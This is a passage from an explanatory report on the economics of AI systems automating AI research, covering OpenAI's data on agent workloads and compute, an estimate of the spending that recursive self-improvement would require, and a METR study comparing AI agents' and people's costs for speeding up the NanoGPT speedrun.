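Little of this spending seems to go toward improving foresight. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction, far behind writing code. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August 2026, though OpenAI's compute had grown as well. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

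*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that spending on running AI researchers would have to grow much more. One of its methods, based on a 2023 study, assumes that gaining a point on the capabilities index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI researcher. A point then raises total research effort by that percentage multiplied by the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers. If a point is worth 30% more copies, that share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. If it is worth only 15% more, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. The 2023 study is old, and a company that spent half its budget on running AI researchers would have much less left for training.

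There is also some evidence that extra thinking soon yields little. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the NanoGPT speedrun from its March 2026 record. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People improved the record at a steadier cost of about $2,500 per 1% speedup, though this counts only their working time, while the agents' costs include chips for experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* explains that METR based the human figure partly on interviews with two of the most active contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.
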